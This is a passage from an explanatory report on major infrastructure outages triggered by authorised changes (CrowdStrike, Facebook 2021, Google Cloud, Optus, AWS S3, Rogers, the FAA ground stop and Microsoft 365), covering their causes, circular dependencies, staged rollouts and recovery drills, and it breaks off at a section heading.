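CrowdStrike wrote in its quarterly report for the period to 30 April 2026 that the two sides were still in discovery, when they exchange evidence before a trial. A federal court in Texas dismissed a separate suit by airline passengers in June 2025 and another by shareholders in January 2026. The passengers lost their appeal on 20 May 2026, and the shareholders did not appeal. CrowdStrike is also answering requests for information from the US Department of Justice and the SEC about the outage and how the company recorded some of its revenue.

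### CrowdStrike's repairs

CrowdStrike changed its software, tests and release method. The table lists the main repairs and their likely effect on a file like the one CrowdStrike sent on 19 July. Where the company gave no exact date, "by 6 August" means that its report of that date described the repair as finished.

| Repair | Date in 2024 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Build tools check the number of inputs a template provides | 27 July | CrowdStrike finds the mismatch before releasing the sensor |
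| Validator allows only a wildcard in the 21st field | By 6 August | Validator rejects the file |
| Engineers test every new rule, as well as every new template | By 6 August | A test computer crashes |
| Sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it | Added 25 July, due for general release by 9 August | Windows keeps running |
| CrowdStrike releases rules in stages | By 6 August | A small group of computers crashes |
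| Customers choose where and when to accept new files | By 6 August | Customers can hold the file back from their most important computers |

CrowdStrike also corrected the sensor to supply all 21 values and began testing every field in every template with something other than a wildcard. It hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and started an independent review of its process from development to release.

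The first repairs in the table address errors in the rules and templates, and CrowdStrike says that the exact failure of 19 July can no longer happen. The staged release protects against unforeseen faults. CrowdStrike now sends a new rule to a canary group and then to increasingly large groups, called deployment rings, pausing between them to collect data. Under this system, the first rule to use the 21st field would have crashed computers in the canary group before it reached the larger groups.

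Letting customers control when their computers receive a file also limits how far a faulty one can spread. A hospital could let its office computers receive a file a day before the machines in its operating theatres, but those machines would go without the new protection for that day. None of the fixes CrowdStrike listed requires a second person to approve each file.

### Microsoft's changes to Windows

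CrowdStrike wrote the faulty file, but Microsoft could change the rules for companies whose software runs inside Windows. Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss how they release updates. *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (Microsoft, 2024) describes the meeting. At that point, Microsoft was offering to share practices, tools and data.

By the following summer, Microsoft had introduced requirements for companies in its programme for makers of security software. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) sets out the new terms, under which these companies must release updates gradually through deployment rings, monitor the results and test how they would respond to an incident. The terms apply to security product updates generally, so they cover channel files, which CrowdStrike had released immediately, as well as sensor software,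 which it had handled more cautiously.

Microsoft also began building a way for security products to run outside the kernel. In June 2025, it announced that a group of security companies would receive a private preview in July to start developing products for it. Microsoft's David Weston told the trade publication CRN that dozens of companies had sent in specifications, some of them hundreds of pages long (*Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*).

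If the sensor ran as an ordinary program outside the kernel, Windows could close it after the same out-of-bounds read and keep running. The computer would temporarily lose some protection, but it could still download a corrected file without a visit from a technician. Moving the sensor would not make its rules more accurate, however, and it is difficult to give security software enough visibility and control from outside the kernel. In August 2024, CrowdStrike wrote that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver.

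## How did Facebook and others lose the tools they needed to undo a change?

Unlike CrowdStrike, which could withdraw its bad file, Facebook's engineers could not undo their mistake for hours. A maintenance command on 4 October 2021 cut the links between the company's data centres and disabled most of the tools for restoring them. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide for about six hours.

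### A command to measure capacity

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over the backbone, a private network with tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Engineers often take part of it offline to repair a cable, add capacity or update the software on a router, a machine that directs traffic. In an account published the next day, Facebook (2021) explained that a command sent to assess available capacity during one of these routine jobs took down every connection in the backbone.

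Facebook had an audit tool for blocking dangerous commands, but another latent fault, a bug in the tool, let this one through.

Facebook did not say who issued the command or whether a second person had reviewed it. It blamed "the system that manages our global backbone network capacity", so an engineer may have started a maintenance job and left software to send the commands. The only check it mentioned is the audit tool. The title of a conference talk summary, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), suggests what the job did. Engineers drain a router by moving traffic off it before they work on it, which is harmless as long as other routers can take the traffic, but on 4 October there were none left. Anyone who approved the job based on its purpose would have thought they were approving a measurement.

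### Why Facebook vanished from the internet

The loss of the backbone set off a second failure involving DNS and BGP, two of the internet's basic systems. DNS turns a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a server. Networks use BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol, to announce to one another which addresses they can deliver traffic to.

Facebook ran its DNS servers in small facilities around the world. It had programmed the servers to withdraw their BGP routes if they lost contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one facility has a bad connection, because users can then go to a healthy one. But when the backbone went down, every facility lost contact at once and withdrew its routes. The DNS servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could no longer find them.

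Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS service, saw the failure from outside. In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx report a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC. Ten minutes later, Cloudflare's service could no longer look up facebook.com. Its engineers first suspected a fault in their own systems, but by 15:58 they had noticed that the routes to Facebook's DNS servers were gone. Because apps and frustrated users kept retrying, DNS services worldwide received 30 times as many queries as usual. This put a load on companies that had no part in Facebook's change, although Cloudflare's own service coped well.

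Geoff Huston, writing in APNIC's *Learning from Facebook's mistakes* (2021), thought Facebook's settings had sped up its disappearance. DNS services keep copies of recent answers for as long as the owner of the name allows. Facebook allowed only a short time, so the copies soon expired.

### Locked out

Facebook's engineers would normally have connected to the routers over the company's network, but that network was down. Operators keep out-of-band access for such emergencies, which is a way to reach equipment without using the failed network, such as a separate telephone line to each data centre. Facebook's out-of-band access was also down. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages had stopped working because they needed DNS.

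Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. It had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to alter, even for someone standing next to them, so the engineers needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures before they could start work.

Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reported that employees elsewhere lost their company email and could not enter their offices because their badges had stopped working. *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* (2021), a post on the networking blog ipSpace.net, repeated a claim that someone needed an angle grinder to reach the routers. Huston called the reports of locked offices fanciful. Facebook's account confirms that getting into the data centres was slow but does not mention badges or power tools.

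After the backbone was restored, the engineers still could not switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have endangered the electrical equipment or caused new crashes. They increased the load gradually, as they had practised in "storm" drills, in which Facebook deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. None of these drills had simulated the loss of the backbone.

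Cloudflare could look up facebook.com again at about 21:20, five hours and 40 minutes after the burst of routing changes. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, put the outage at more than seven hours, probably because Facebook's services took longer to recover than the domain name lookups. Even the shorter time is about 11 times the half-hour response assumed in the simple model of harm. In that model, the response time doesn't depend on the change, but Facebook's change slowed the response.

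### What Facebook left unexplained

Huston called Facebook's first statement, four paragraphs published on the day of the outage, "comprehensively uninformative". He argued that services this widely used are a matter of public safety and that their operators should publish full accounts of failures, as the aviation industry does. He doubted that Facebook would release a fuller account, but when he learned that it had, he linked to it under his article and repeated that the whole industry needed to learn from such failures.

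The fuller account did not satisfy everyone on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators. Nussbacher (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, had already asked why Facebook could not reach its routers out of band. After reading the new account, Nussbacher asked which command could have had that effect, and whether the loss of DNS had also broken the out-of-band access. That is plausible because, as Maimon (2021) noted, a company's internal DNS can hold the names of its routers, tools, door controls and network documents, and even of the out-of-band network. The ipSpace post suggested that the emergency entry points might have needed a central server to check logins. These were outsiders' guesses, and Facebook's account does not settle the matter.

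The engineers also disagreed about the design. Ohta (2021) thought that withdrawing the routes of a failing DNS server was bad engineering, and that internal tools should have been able to reach the servers anyway. Others wondered whether Facebook should have kept some DNS servers on another company's network. Beecher (2021) replied that this would not have helped users, who would have received addresses they could not connect to. He was probably right, since the data centres were cut off regardless of DNS, but the outside servers might still have helped an engineer look up a router's name.

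Facebook declined to tell *Communications of the ACM* more about the audit tool for its article *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* Fred Cohen, a security consultant, told the magazine that no single act should have such large consequences and that Facebook had been negligent. His first point stands whatever the details, but the charge of negligence is harder to judge without knowing how the tool worked or what other safeguards Facebook had.

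Facebook, which renamed itself Meta later in 2021, returned to the subject in conference talks in 2022. Gergely, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, thought in June 2026 that the company had handled the aftermath well, with a postmortem and an apology. Facebook published its main account within a day, whereas CrowdStrike took 18 days to publish its full technical report. But outside engineers can check the central explanation only in CrowdStrike's report.

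### Circular dependencies

Facebook's engineers needed DNS to repair the backbone, but they couldn't bring DNS back until the backbone was working. Engineers call it a circular dependency when two systems each need the other to work. It can go unnoticed for years because it causes no trouble while both systems are running.

The hypothetical online shop could easily lock out its own engineers. Suppose they must log in before they can send out a corrected settings file, and the login service reads its settings from that same file. If a bad file breaks the login service, nobody can log in to replace it.

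*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google lost access to an internal password manager in 2012. Thousands of employees received an email saying that the WiFi password on the company's buses had changed, and so many looked it up that they overwhelmed the password manager. The service had not failed in five years, so the engineer on call had never dealt with an outage. To restart it, staff needed a smart card from a locked safe, but they had stored the safe's combination in the password manager. Engineers in Australia drilled their safe open, but the card seemed not to work because they were putting it into the reader the wrong way round.

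Companies rarely plan such loops. Meta (2022) explained that they grow out of sensible decisions to share services, since it would be wasteful for every team to build its own system for storing data or distributing settings. Some of its lowest-level recovery tools came to depend on obscure services after a routine upgrade of the Python programming language. Some emergency tools needed part of the company's website to be working, because permission checks tied them to its web front end. A reviewer could easily have read and approved one of these updates, because the danger lay in how the updated tool was connected to other systems.

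Many other operators have run into such loops. The Canadian telecom company Rogers lost its management network during its 2022 outage, Amazon could not update its own status page in 2017, and many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings during an outage in November 2025.

### Google Cloud, 2 June 2019

Google's 2019 network outage began with automated maintenance, and the resulting congestion slowed the repair. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2019), software started a maintenance event at one location and listed programs to stop. A bug allowed it to stop programs at other locations too, including those that made up the network's control plane, which Google had mistakenly configured to stop during maintenance.

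The report does not mention anyone approving this particular event. People at Google had presumably approved the automation and its settings earlier, which would count as a standing approval. The settings were usually harmless, so earlier maintenance had not revealed the problem.

Google had designed the network to keep running for a while without its control plane. It did so for only a few minutes before withdrawing BGP routes between some locations and losing much of its capacity.

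| Pacific time | Minutes since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | 0 | Automation begins stopping programs |
| 11:47 | 2 | Engineers receive alerts, and the first users notice problems |
| 13:01 | 76 | Engineers have found the cause and halt the automation |
| 14:03 | 138 | They begin sending out a rebuilt configuration |
| 15:19 | 214 | Network capacity starts to return |
| 16:10 | 265 | Full service resumes |

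Google's engineers kept some access, but their tools competed with customers' traffic on a congested network, and some failed. The engineers gave less urgent traffic a lower priority and sent colleagues to secure facilities built to withstand catastrophes. On another mailing list, Sprickman (2019), in *Google network issues*, joked that the cloud apparently had no separate management network. This was only partly fair, because Google's *Emergency Response* describes "panic rooms" with backup access to live systems, which engineers had used when a different change broke many of the company's internal applications. Google also had backup plans in 2019, but they took time to put into effect.

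The trouble with access explains only part of the delay. Recovery took more than three hours after the engineers had found the cause, largely because the control programs had lost their configuration data when they stopped. Halting the automation therefore didn't undo the change, and the engineers had to rebuild the data and send it out over a damaged network. Google promised to keep a saved copy of the data at each location, which it expected to cut recovery time by a factor of ten. It also promised to let the network run for longer without the control programs and to test its emergency tools against this kind of failure.

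### Optus, 8 November 2023

At 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023, Optus, Australia's second-largest telecom operator, lost its entire national network. The trigger was a software upgrade that Optus's Singaporean owner, Singtel, was carrying out at an internet exchange in North America. Public accounts describe the upgrade as scheduled and routine but do not identify who approved it.

During the upgrade, Optus received its routing information through a different Singtel router. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, the new information spread through the network and exceeded a preset safety limit on about 90 of Optus's routers, which then disconnected themselves to avoid an overload. The limit was a default set by the manufacturer, Cisco, and the chief executive said her team had not known about it. As with Facebook's DNS servers, a precaution that made sense for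 one machine was disastrous when every machine took it at once. Optus had plenty of spare routers, but they all had the same limit.

The companies disagreed about who was to blame. Optus first emphasised the upgrade, Singtel replied that the upgrade was not the root cause, and Cisco said its routers had performed as configured. Optus then agreed that the upgrade was only the trigger. This seems right, since any other large increase in routing information could have had the same effect.

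The network team was fully at work by 4:37 a.m. but did not begin rebooting the network until 10:30. Customers' internet connections started to return at 10:38, and Optus declared the outage over at 4 p.m., almost 12 hours after it began.

Optus staff had to work on more than 100 devices at 14 sites. They did some of this remotely but had to visit several sites in person, according to Optus's submission to parliament, reproduced by Worthington (2023) in *Optus Outage Origins (OOO, nasty)*. A government review later recommended requiring operators to be able to reach and activate their network management tools remotely even when the core network is down. The government accepted the recommendation in April 2024.

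The outage also stopped at least 2,697 calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero, though Optus first reported 229. A phone without service from its own operator can normally place an emergency call through a rival. Optus's 4G and 5G towers shut down automatically, but some 3G towers kept transmitting even though they could not carry calls. According to the government review, some nearby phones therefore did not look for another network. If those towers had also shut down, the phones would normally have tried a rival's network.

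Optus had a smaller but deadlier failure on 18 September 2025, when a routine firewall upgrade blocked emergency calls while ordinary calls still connected by another route. RNZ (2025) linked two deaths to the outage and reported that an independent review had found at least ten mistakes. According to RNZ, Optus had given its contractor, Nokia, incorrect instructions, and Nokia had "selected and approved" an incorrect method, so approval did take place in this case but did not catch the error.

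### Does security have to slow the owners down?

Facebook's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, acknowledged that the company's protections against intruders had slowed its engineers. He thought the trade-off was worthwhile, because the protections improve security every day, while an outage like this should be rare. The outage cost Facebook about $60 million, according to an estimate quoted by Communications of the ACM. That loss is hard to weigh against the benefit, because nobody can count the break-ins the protections prevented.

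Janardhan's argument works well for the locked buildings and the tamper-resistant routers. It does not explain why the out-of-band access failed, since an emergency connection can be secure without depending on the backbone. Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM, pointed out in the magazine that if one command could disconnect the whole network, an intruder who got far enough inside could send it too. Facebook could therefore have made itself safer against both attacks and accidents, without slowing any repair, by limiting how many routers one command could affect.

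Still, making emergency tools easier to use can make them less secure. Even during a disaster, an operator must check that the person giving orders is an employee. At Meta, programs identify themselves with digital certificates, so engineers have to restore the service that issues certificates before they can restore much else. An operator could avoid this by giving a few people keys that work without any central server, but a stolen key would then be harder to cancel. Joyner, McCune and colleagues note in *Design for Recovery* that rollback can also weaken security, because returning to an older version of a program may bring back its security holes.

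### Separate access and rehearsed repairs

Huston advised separating the systems that control a service from the service itself, and giving them their own equipment, routes and DNS names. Another contributor to the NANOG discussion, scott, suggested putting a telephone line and a modem in the data centre, connected to a computer that could reach the routers. This would be cheap and would not need the backbone or DNS. But it would also give intruders another way in, and an unused line may fail without anyone noticing until it is needed. Some Optus staff carried SIM cards for rival networks, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency*. These could help staff talk to one another, but they would not have reconnected a router.

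Separate access also has to stay separate as the software around it changes. Meta built a testing system called BellJar partly for this purpose. It gives engineers a few virtual machines that are cut off from every other Meta system, as they would be in a total outage. The engineers list the few outside services their system may use, such as DNS, and BellJar then follows their written recovery procedure. The test passes only if the system recovers. Teams can run it on every new version of their software, so an update that adds an unlisted dependency should fail before release. When they first used BellJar, many teams discovered dependencies they had not known about.

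BellJar did not catch everything. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a near miss at Meta, which a notice for a Meta talk appears to date to March 2025. Meta released a faulty version of the scheduler, the program that starts and stops other programs in a data centre. It wrongly stopped some programs, including a data store that the scheduler itself needed. The scheduler then failed too, and engineers could not undo the release in the normal way because that required the scheduler. Meta had designed its systems to avoid this kind of loop, but one had still formed.

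Two precautions kept the damage small. Meta had released the change in stages, so it affected only one data centre, and engineers could send users elsewhere while they worked. They also had an emergency tool for starting programs without a scheduler, which they used to run a temporary copy of the scheduler with the faulty code switched off. Once the normal scheduler had recovered, they rolled back the release. In 2021, Facebook's engineers had no working data centre to send users to and no working way into their systems. After the near miss, Meta made regular recovery drills mandatory, because outages are so rare that engineers were not used to the emergency tools.

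Drills can also expose faults that reviewers miss. Meta (2026) described exercises in which it cut the power to entire regions, each containing several data centres, without preparing them first. While developing these exercises, engineers found that the shutdown signal also stopped the programs coordinating the shutdown, so other programs never received the signal and were left stranded. Meta fixed this by letting the coordinating programs ignore the signal.

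Rehearsals help most with failures like the ones rehearsed, and companies tend to rehearse smaller failures than the ones that hurt them most. Facebook had practised losing a region but not the backbone. Optus had practised losing Western Australia, but its head of networks told a Senate inquiry that it had no plan for an outage of the whole network, according to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*. A full-scale drill is risky because it can cause the outage it is meant to prepare for. Meta ran its power-cut drills much like a staged rollout. It started with regions not yet in use and copies of real ones, moved to its newest and smallest working regions, and only then cut power to large ones.

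## How did authorised maintenance bring down S3, Rogers and the FAA's network?

Authorised maintenance caused Facebook's worldwide outage, and it has also caused large failures confined to one region or country. Amazon's S3 storage service failed in one American region in 2017, the telecom company Rogers failed across Canada in 2022, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States in 2026. In each case one failure led to others, rather than the same change being copied to many machines, so equipment that nobody had touched was also affected. Microsoft 365 failed in a similar way the day before the FAA's network did, though its outage crossed borders.

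### Amazon S3, 28 February 2017

S3 belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and stores files for other companies' websites and apps. On the morning of 28 February, AWS engineers were investigating why the billing system in the northern Virginia region was running slowly. One of them ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer was authorised to run it and was following an established playbook, but entered one input incorrectly, so the command removed more servers than intended.

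Someone at AWS had presumably given the playbook standing approval, and the engineer then acted on their own authority. AWS does not mention a second person checking the input. A playbook can set the steps in advance, but someone still has to specify the servers each time, which is where the mistake occurred.

The extra servers supported two other parts of S3. The index subsystem records where every file in the region is, so S3 needs it to read, list, store or delete anything. The placement subsystem chooses where to put new files, and it needs a working index. Both subsystems lost so much capacity that engineers had to restart them completely, and without the index S3 could not find the files it still had in storage.

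The failure then spread to whatever relied on S3. Other AWS services in the region could not start new virtual servers or load some saved data. CBS News' *Amazon Web Services outage causes widespread internet problems* reported trouble at thousands of websites and apps, including Down Detector, which people use to check whether other sites are down.

| Pacific time | Time since the command | Event |
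|---|---|---|
| 9:37 a.m. | 0 | The command removes too many servers |
| 9:40 a.m. | 3 minutes | S3 is completely down in the region |
| 11:37 a.m. | 2 hours | AWS can update its status page again |
| 12:26 p.m. | 2 hours 49 minutes | The index begins to handle reading, listing and deleting |
| 1:18 p.m. | 3 hours 41 minutes | The index has fully recovered |
| 1:54 p.m. | 4 hours 17 minutes | Placement has recovered, and S3 works normally |

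The 9:40 figure comes from outside monitoring, reported in ThousandEyes' *aws s3 outage likely caused by internal network issue*. ThousandEyes could see the failure at once but wrongly guessed that an internal network issue had caused it.

Restarting took so long partly because placement had to wait for the index, and partly because AWS had to check that the index's records were intact before relying on them. S3 had also grown enormously in the many years since anyone had last restarted either subsystem in a large region. AWS had designed S3 to lose a lot of capacity with little effect on customers, and its engineers routinely removed and replaced servers, which was the step that went wrong. They had almost no practice at the restart needed to repair it.

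For the first two hours, AWS could not report the trouble properly on its status page, because the tool for updating the page depended on S3. In the meantime, AWS posted on Twitter and put a banner on the page. This was a circular dependency like Facebook's, though it blocked announcements and not the repair. AWS later changed the tool to run in several regions.

AWS also changed the tool that runs the command so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. If a subsystem had 1,000 servers and needed at least 800, the tool would accept a command to remove 20 and reject one to remove 300, whoever typed it. In the earlier formula, this greatly reduces *H* but barely affects *p*, since engineers will mistype just as often. The protection depends on AWS keeping the minimum up to date as S3 grows.

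The company began checking its other tools for similar gaps. It also brought forward a plan to divide the index into smaller, separate parts that engineers could restart and test more easily.

### Rogers, 8 July 2022

Rogers carried its mobile, home phone and internet traffic over one shared core network, which it was upgrading in seven phases. During the sixth phase, staff deleted a filter from some routers, and more than 12 million customers lost service for about a day. The fullest public account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, though the published version leaves out confidential details.

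The filter was on Rogers's distribution routers, which connect customers to the core. These routers learned the internet's full list of routes from other networks through BGP. The core routers also used OSPF, a second system that handles the much shorter list of routes inside a company's own network. The filter limited which routes passed from BGP into OSPF.

Rogers's staff deleted the filter to tidy up the routers' settings, starting with the first router at 4:43 a.m. Eastern time. The standard settings then let the full internet list through, and the core routers ran out of memory and processing power. The core began to fail within two minutes of the first change, and by 4:58 none of its routers could handle traffic, so even the half-hour response in the simple model would have come too late.

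Xona Partners concluded that a limit on how much routing data each core router would accept could have prevented the failure. As Optus's outage showed, such a limit does not help if the routers disconnect themselves when they reach it. The limit has to make a router either discard the excess data and keep working, or disconnect only from the source of that data.

#### How the risk rating fell

Rogers had rated the first phase of the upgrade as high risk and later ones as medium. Its rating algorithm gave credit for earlier successes, so the rating had fallen to low by the sixth phase. A low rating meant that the change did not require extra scrutiny, approval from more senior staff or laboratory testing. The review does not name anyone who approved the change, but it finds that Rogers's audits of proposed settings failed to flag the deletion.

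Five successes are weak evidence that the next change will be safe, even when the changes are identical. A type of change that goes wrong one time in ten will still succeed five times in a row 59% of the time. Rogers's changes also weren't identical. The filter was in place during the earlier phases, so their success was almost no evidence of how the network would run without it. CrowdStrike trusted its template for a similar reason after four rules had worked.

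Xona Partners thought Rogers should have treated this kind of routing change as high risk regardless of the earlier phases, and tested it in a laboratory first. It also advised operators to make their test networks closely resemble the real one. A small test network without the internet's full list of routes might have run normally after the deletion, without revealing the problem.

#### Fourteen hours to find the cause

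Rogers's engineers managed the routers through a network that relied on the failed core, so those working remotely lost access. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company, and staff took just over two hours to reach the centre. Most employees also used Rogers phones, so almost five hours into the outage the company began sending SIM cards from rival operators to its remote sites.

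At first, the engineers could not read the failed routers' error logs. Rogers had made several changes during the same overnight maintenance, and two of them looked like possible causes. The engineers concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the fault was in the distribution routers that were flooding them. At 6 a.m., Rogers's chief technology officer warned his counterparts at the rival companies Bell and Telus about possible cyberattacks.

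Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, more than half of the outage. Making one change at a time would have left fewer possible causes to check, though it would also have made the upgrade take longer. Rogers had not set up automatic rollback, in which a router returns to its previous settings unless the engineer confirms the new ones within a set time. This is useful when a change cuts off the engineer who made it, because the router reverts without further action. Xona Partners could not tell whether rollback would have helped, because the engineer might have confirmed the change during the two minutes before the core began to fail.

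Restoring service went more smoothly. Millions of phones trying to reconnect at once could have overwhelmed the mobile network, so Rogers let them back on gradually, as it had learned to do from an outage in April 2021.

#### Emergency calls

Many Rogers customers could not reach the emergency number, 9-1-1, because the company's radio towers kept transmitting after its core network had failed, and so most phones did not switch automatically to a rival's network. Some of Optus's towers caused the same problem in Australia 16 months later. A few calls got through on older parts of the Rogers network when the core briefly recovered, and some newer phones switched to another operator on their own. The number of failed calls is not public, and Rogers had no count of those from landlines.

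Rogers took almost four hours to warn the companies that run the 9-1-1 networks, and longer to tell its customers about the outage. Its messages did not explain that removing a phone's SIM card could let it reach 9-1-1 through another operator. No Canadian rule required Rogers to warn the 9-1-1 networks. An American rule adopted later that year requires operators to give such a warning within 30 minutes of discovering this kind of outage.

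Rogers also could not deliver public emergency alerts to its mobile customers, including one sent out that morning for a town in Saskatchewan. Pelmorex, the company that distributes these alerts, learned of the outage from media reports and contacted Rogers itself.

#### Rogers's repairs

Rogers has since added overload protection to its core routers, built a separate management network and replaced its rating algorithm. It also decided to give mobile and fixed-line customers separate cores, so that one failure would be less likely to cut off both services. Xona Partners regarded the shared core as a common way to save money, not a design flaw, but sharing the core made this failure far larger. The CRTC wrote in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers had dealt with the cause of the outage and had confirmed carrying out all the recommended measures.

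### The FAA ground stop, 13 November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, air traffic controllers in several parts of the United States began to have trouble with radio and radar. The FAA halted departures from every American airport. The ground stop lasted several hours, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The FAA counted more than 12,000 cancelled flights that day, according to *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026). *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) gives a total of nearly 20,000, which probably includes cancellations on the following days.

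The FAA's network carries signals between controllers and radio and radar stations that may be hundreds of miles away. A contractor, L3Harris, runs the network and has been modernising it. Investigators traced the trouble to two possible sources, a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network was receiving about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. Modern equipment could easily handle that rate, but the FAA thought the surge might have overwhelmed its older machines. The disruption affected more than half of the 22 centres that control high-altitude flights. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites.

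L3Harris (2026) explained the cause on 30 November. Two types of router in the network were incompatible, and a recent upgrade of one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. Together they set off a "flooding" of messages. Flooding usually means that each router passes a message on to all its neighbours, so one source can add load to distant machines. L3Harris did not explain why the fibre mattered, but the slow copper line may have been limiting the flow of messages.

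L3Harris pointed out that it had spent years testing and qualifying the equipment. Those tests could still have missed the fault, because a router could pass every test on its own but fail when connected to one particular type of router over one kind of line. The number of such combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A network with 20 types of router has 190 possible pairs, and testing each pair over both copper and fibre would take 380 trials. Covering different software versions or heavier traffic would take even more.

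The installation was also routine. In May, L3Harris (2026) had reported adding 150 to 200 new network paths a month with "zero operational disruptions". The company built each new connection before switching to it. L3Harris did not say in its November statement who approved the work at El Dorado, but the pace suggests that the FAA and L3Harris had approved the programme as a whole and treated each site as a standard job.

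L3Harris installed the new routers site by site, which amounts to a very slow staged rollout. This limited the number of new routers and would have contained a fault with only local effects, but it could not stop messages from one site travelling through the whole network. The first bad installation was enough to ground the country's flights, so there was no chance to notice the fault before it did harm.

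The FAA switched off the relevant broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers and paused new router installations nationwide (Revell, 2026, *FAA pauses router installations nationwide after tech issue caused Friday's ground stop*). Scripps News' *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026) identified the routers as Juniper models. L3Harris has asked the manufacturer to change the router's software as a more permanent fix, and has promised better monitoring.

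The FAA had a similar failure in 2009. eWEEK's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* reports that Harris installed a faulty replacement router during planned maintenance. The router did not hand over to its backup, and the failure also shut down a second major site in Georgia. Pilots had to file their flight plans by email or fax.

### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

On 12 November, the day before the ground stop, Microsoft 365 customers began to lose access to email, Teams and other services. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, and affected customers in 74 countries.

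The immediate fault was in the gateway servers that handle traffic to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a latent Windows defect that made these servers stop responding under increased load. The defect affected a configuration that Exchange Online used but ordinary copies of Windows did not. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the defect to a July update. Microsoft had tested its servers, but *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* (iTnews) reports that the newer servers in live use were more vulnerable than those in the test laboratories.

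The defect caused no problems until three ordinary conditions coincided. Planned maintenance had taken some capacity out of service, some Teams traffic had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says this combination would normally have been safe.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a combination can matter. Suppose 100 servers share 9,000 requests a second, and the defect makes a server hang if it receives more than 120 a second. Maintenance removes 10 servers, the Teams traffic adds 10% to the requests, and the daily peak adds another 10%.

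| Conditions | Requests a second | Working servers | Requests per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 9,000 | 100 | 90 |
| Maintenance and Teams traffic | 9,900 | 90 | 110 |
| Maintenance and daily peak | 9,900 | 90 | 110 |
| Teams traffic and daily peak | 10,890 | 100 | 109 |
| All three | 10,890 | 90 | 121 |

The servers exceed the limit only when all three conditions hold, and then only just. When the first server hangs, the others share its requests, which pushes them further over. Once half of the 90 servers have failed, each remaining one receives 242 requests a second. If an engineer restarted one server at a time, it would hang again almost at once unless something held the traffic back.

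Microsoft's service also redistributed traffic automatically when servers failed, which normally protects customers from a broken machine. *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026) lists this as a contributing cause, along with the defect and the limited capacity. More than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft 365 Global Outage Explained As Company Reveals Hidden Software Bug*.

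Since the maintenance was planned, someone at Microsoft had presumably authorised it, perhaps as a routine class of work. That person could have checked whether the remaining servers had enough capacity and wrongly concluded that they did, because the defect had lowered the true limit and nobody had updated the figure. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) says engineers had encountered the defect before, so better sharing of that knowledge might have led to an earlier repair.

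### Small steps and the state of the system

In all four cases, the authorised step was small compared with the failure. Most of the harm depended on the state of the rest of the system, which a description of the step would not normally cover.

| Case | Authorised step | State that made the harm so large |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | Remove a few servers | The tool had no minimum capacity, and the index had become slow to restart |
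| Rogers | Delete a filter | Core routers had no overload limit, and the standard settings let every route through |
| FAA | Install a router and upgrade a circuit | Two types of router were incompatible, and messages could spread nationwide |
| Microsoft 365 | Take some capacity out for maintenance | A hidden defect had reduced how much load the gateways could bear |

S3 differs slightly from the others because the engineer mistyped a command and so did not carry out the step in the playbook. But the same error would have done little harm if the tool had blocked the removal of servers that the index needed.

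The state of a system can also change after someone approves a step. Traffic rises and falls within a day, and S3 had outgrown its old restart times over several years. A check made at the time of the change can use current figures, as AWS's new tool does. This works for conditions the operator knows about and can measure, such as the number of servers left. It would not have helped the FAA, because nobody had identified the incompatibility between the routers. The network needs to limit what any one site can send to the others to protect against a fault like that. L3Harris ended the flood by blocking two sites by hand, and routers that automatically restricted a neighbour's excess messages could have done much the same before the flood reached the control centres.

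## Why do configuration changes reach a whole network at once?

In the maintenance failures, one broken part overloaded or disconnected others. A bad setting can spread more directly, because many large companies run systems that copy each new setting to all their servers within seconds or minutes. Cloudflare, Fastly, Google and Microsoft have all had worldwide outages this way, although at least three of them were releasing their software in stages at the time.

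### How a global configuration system works

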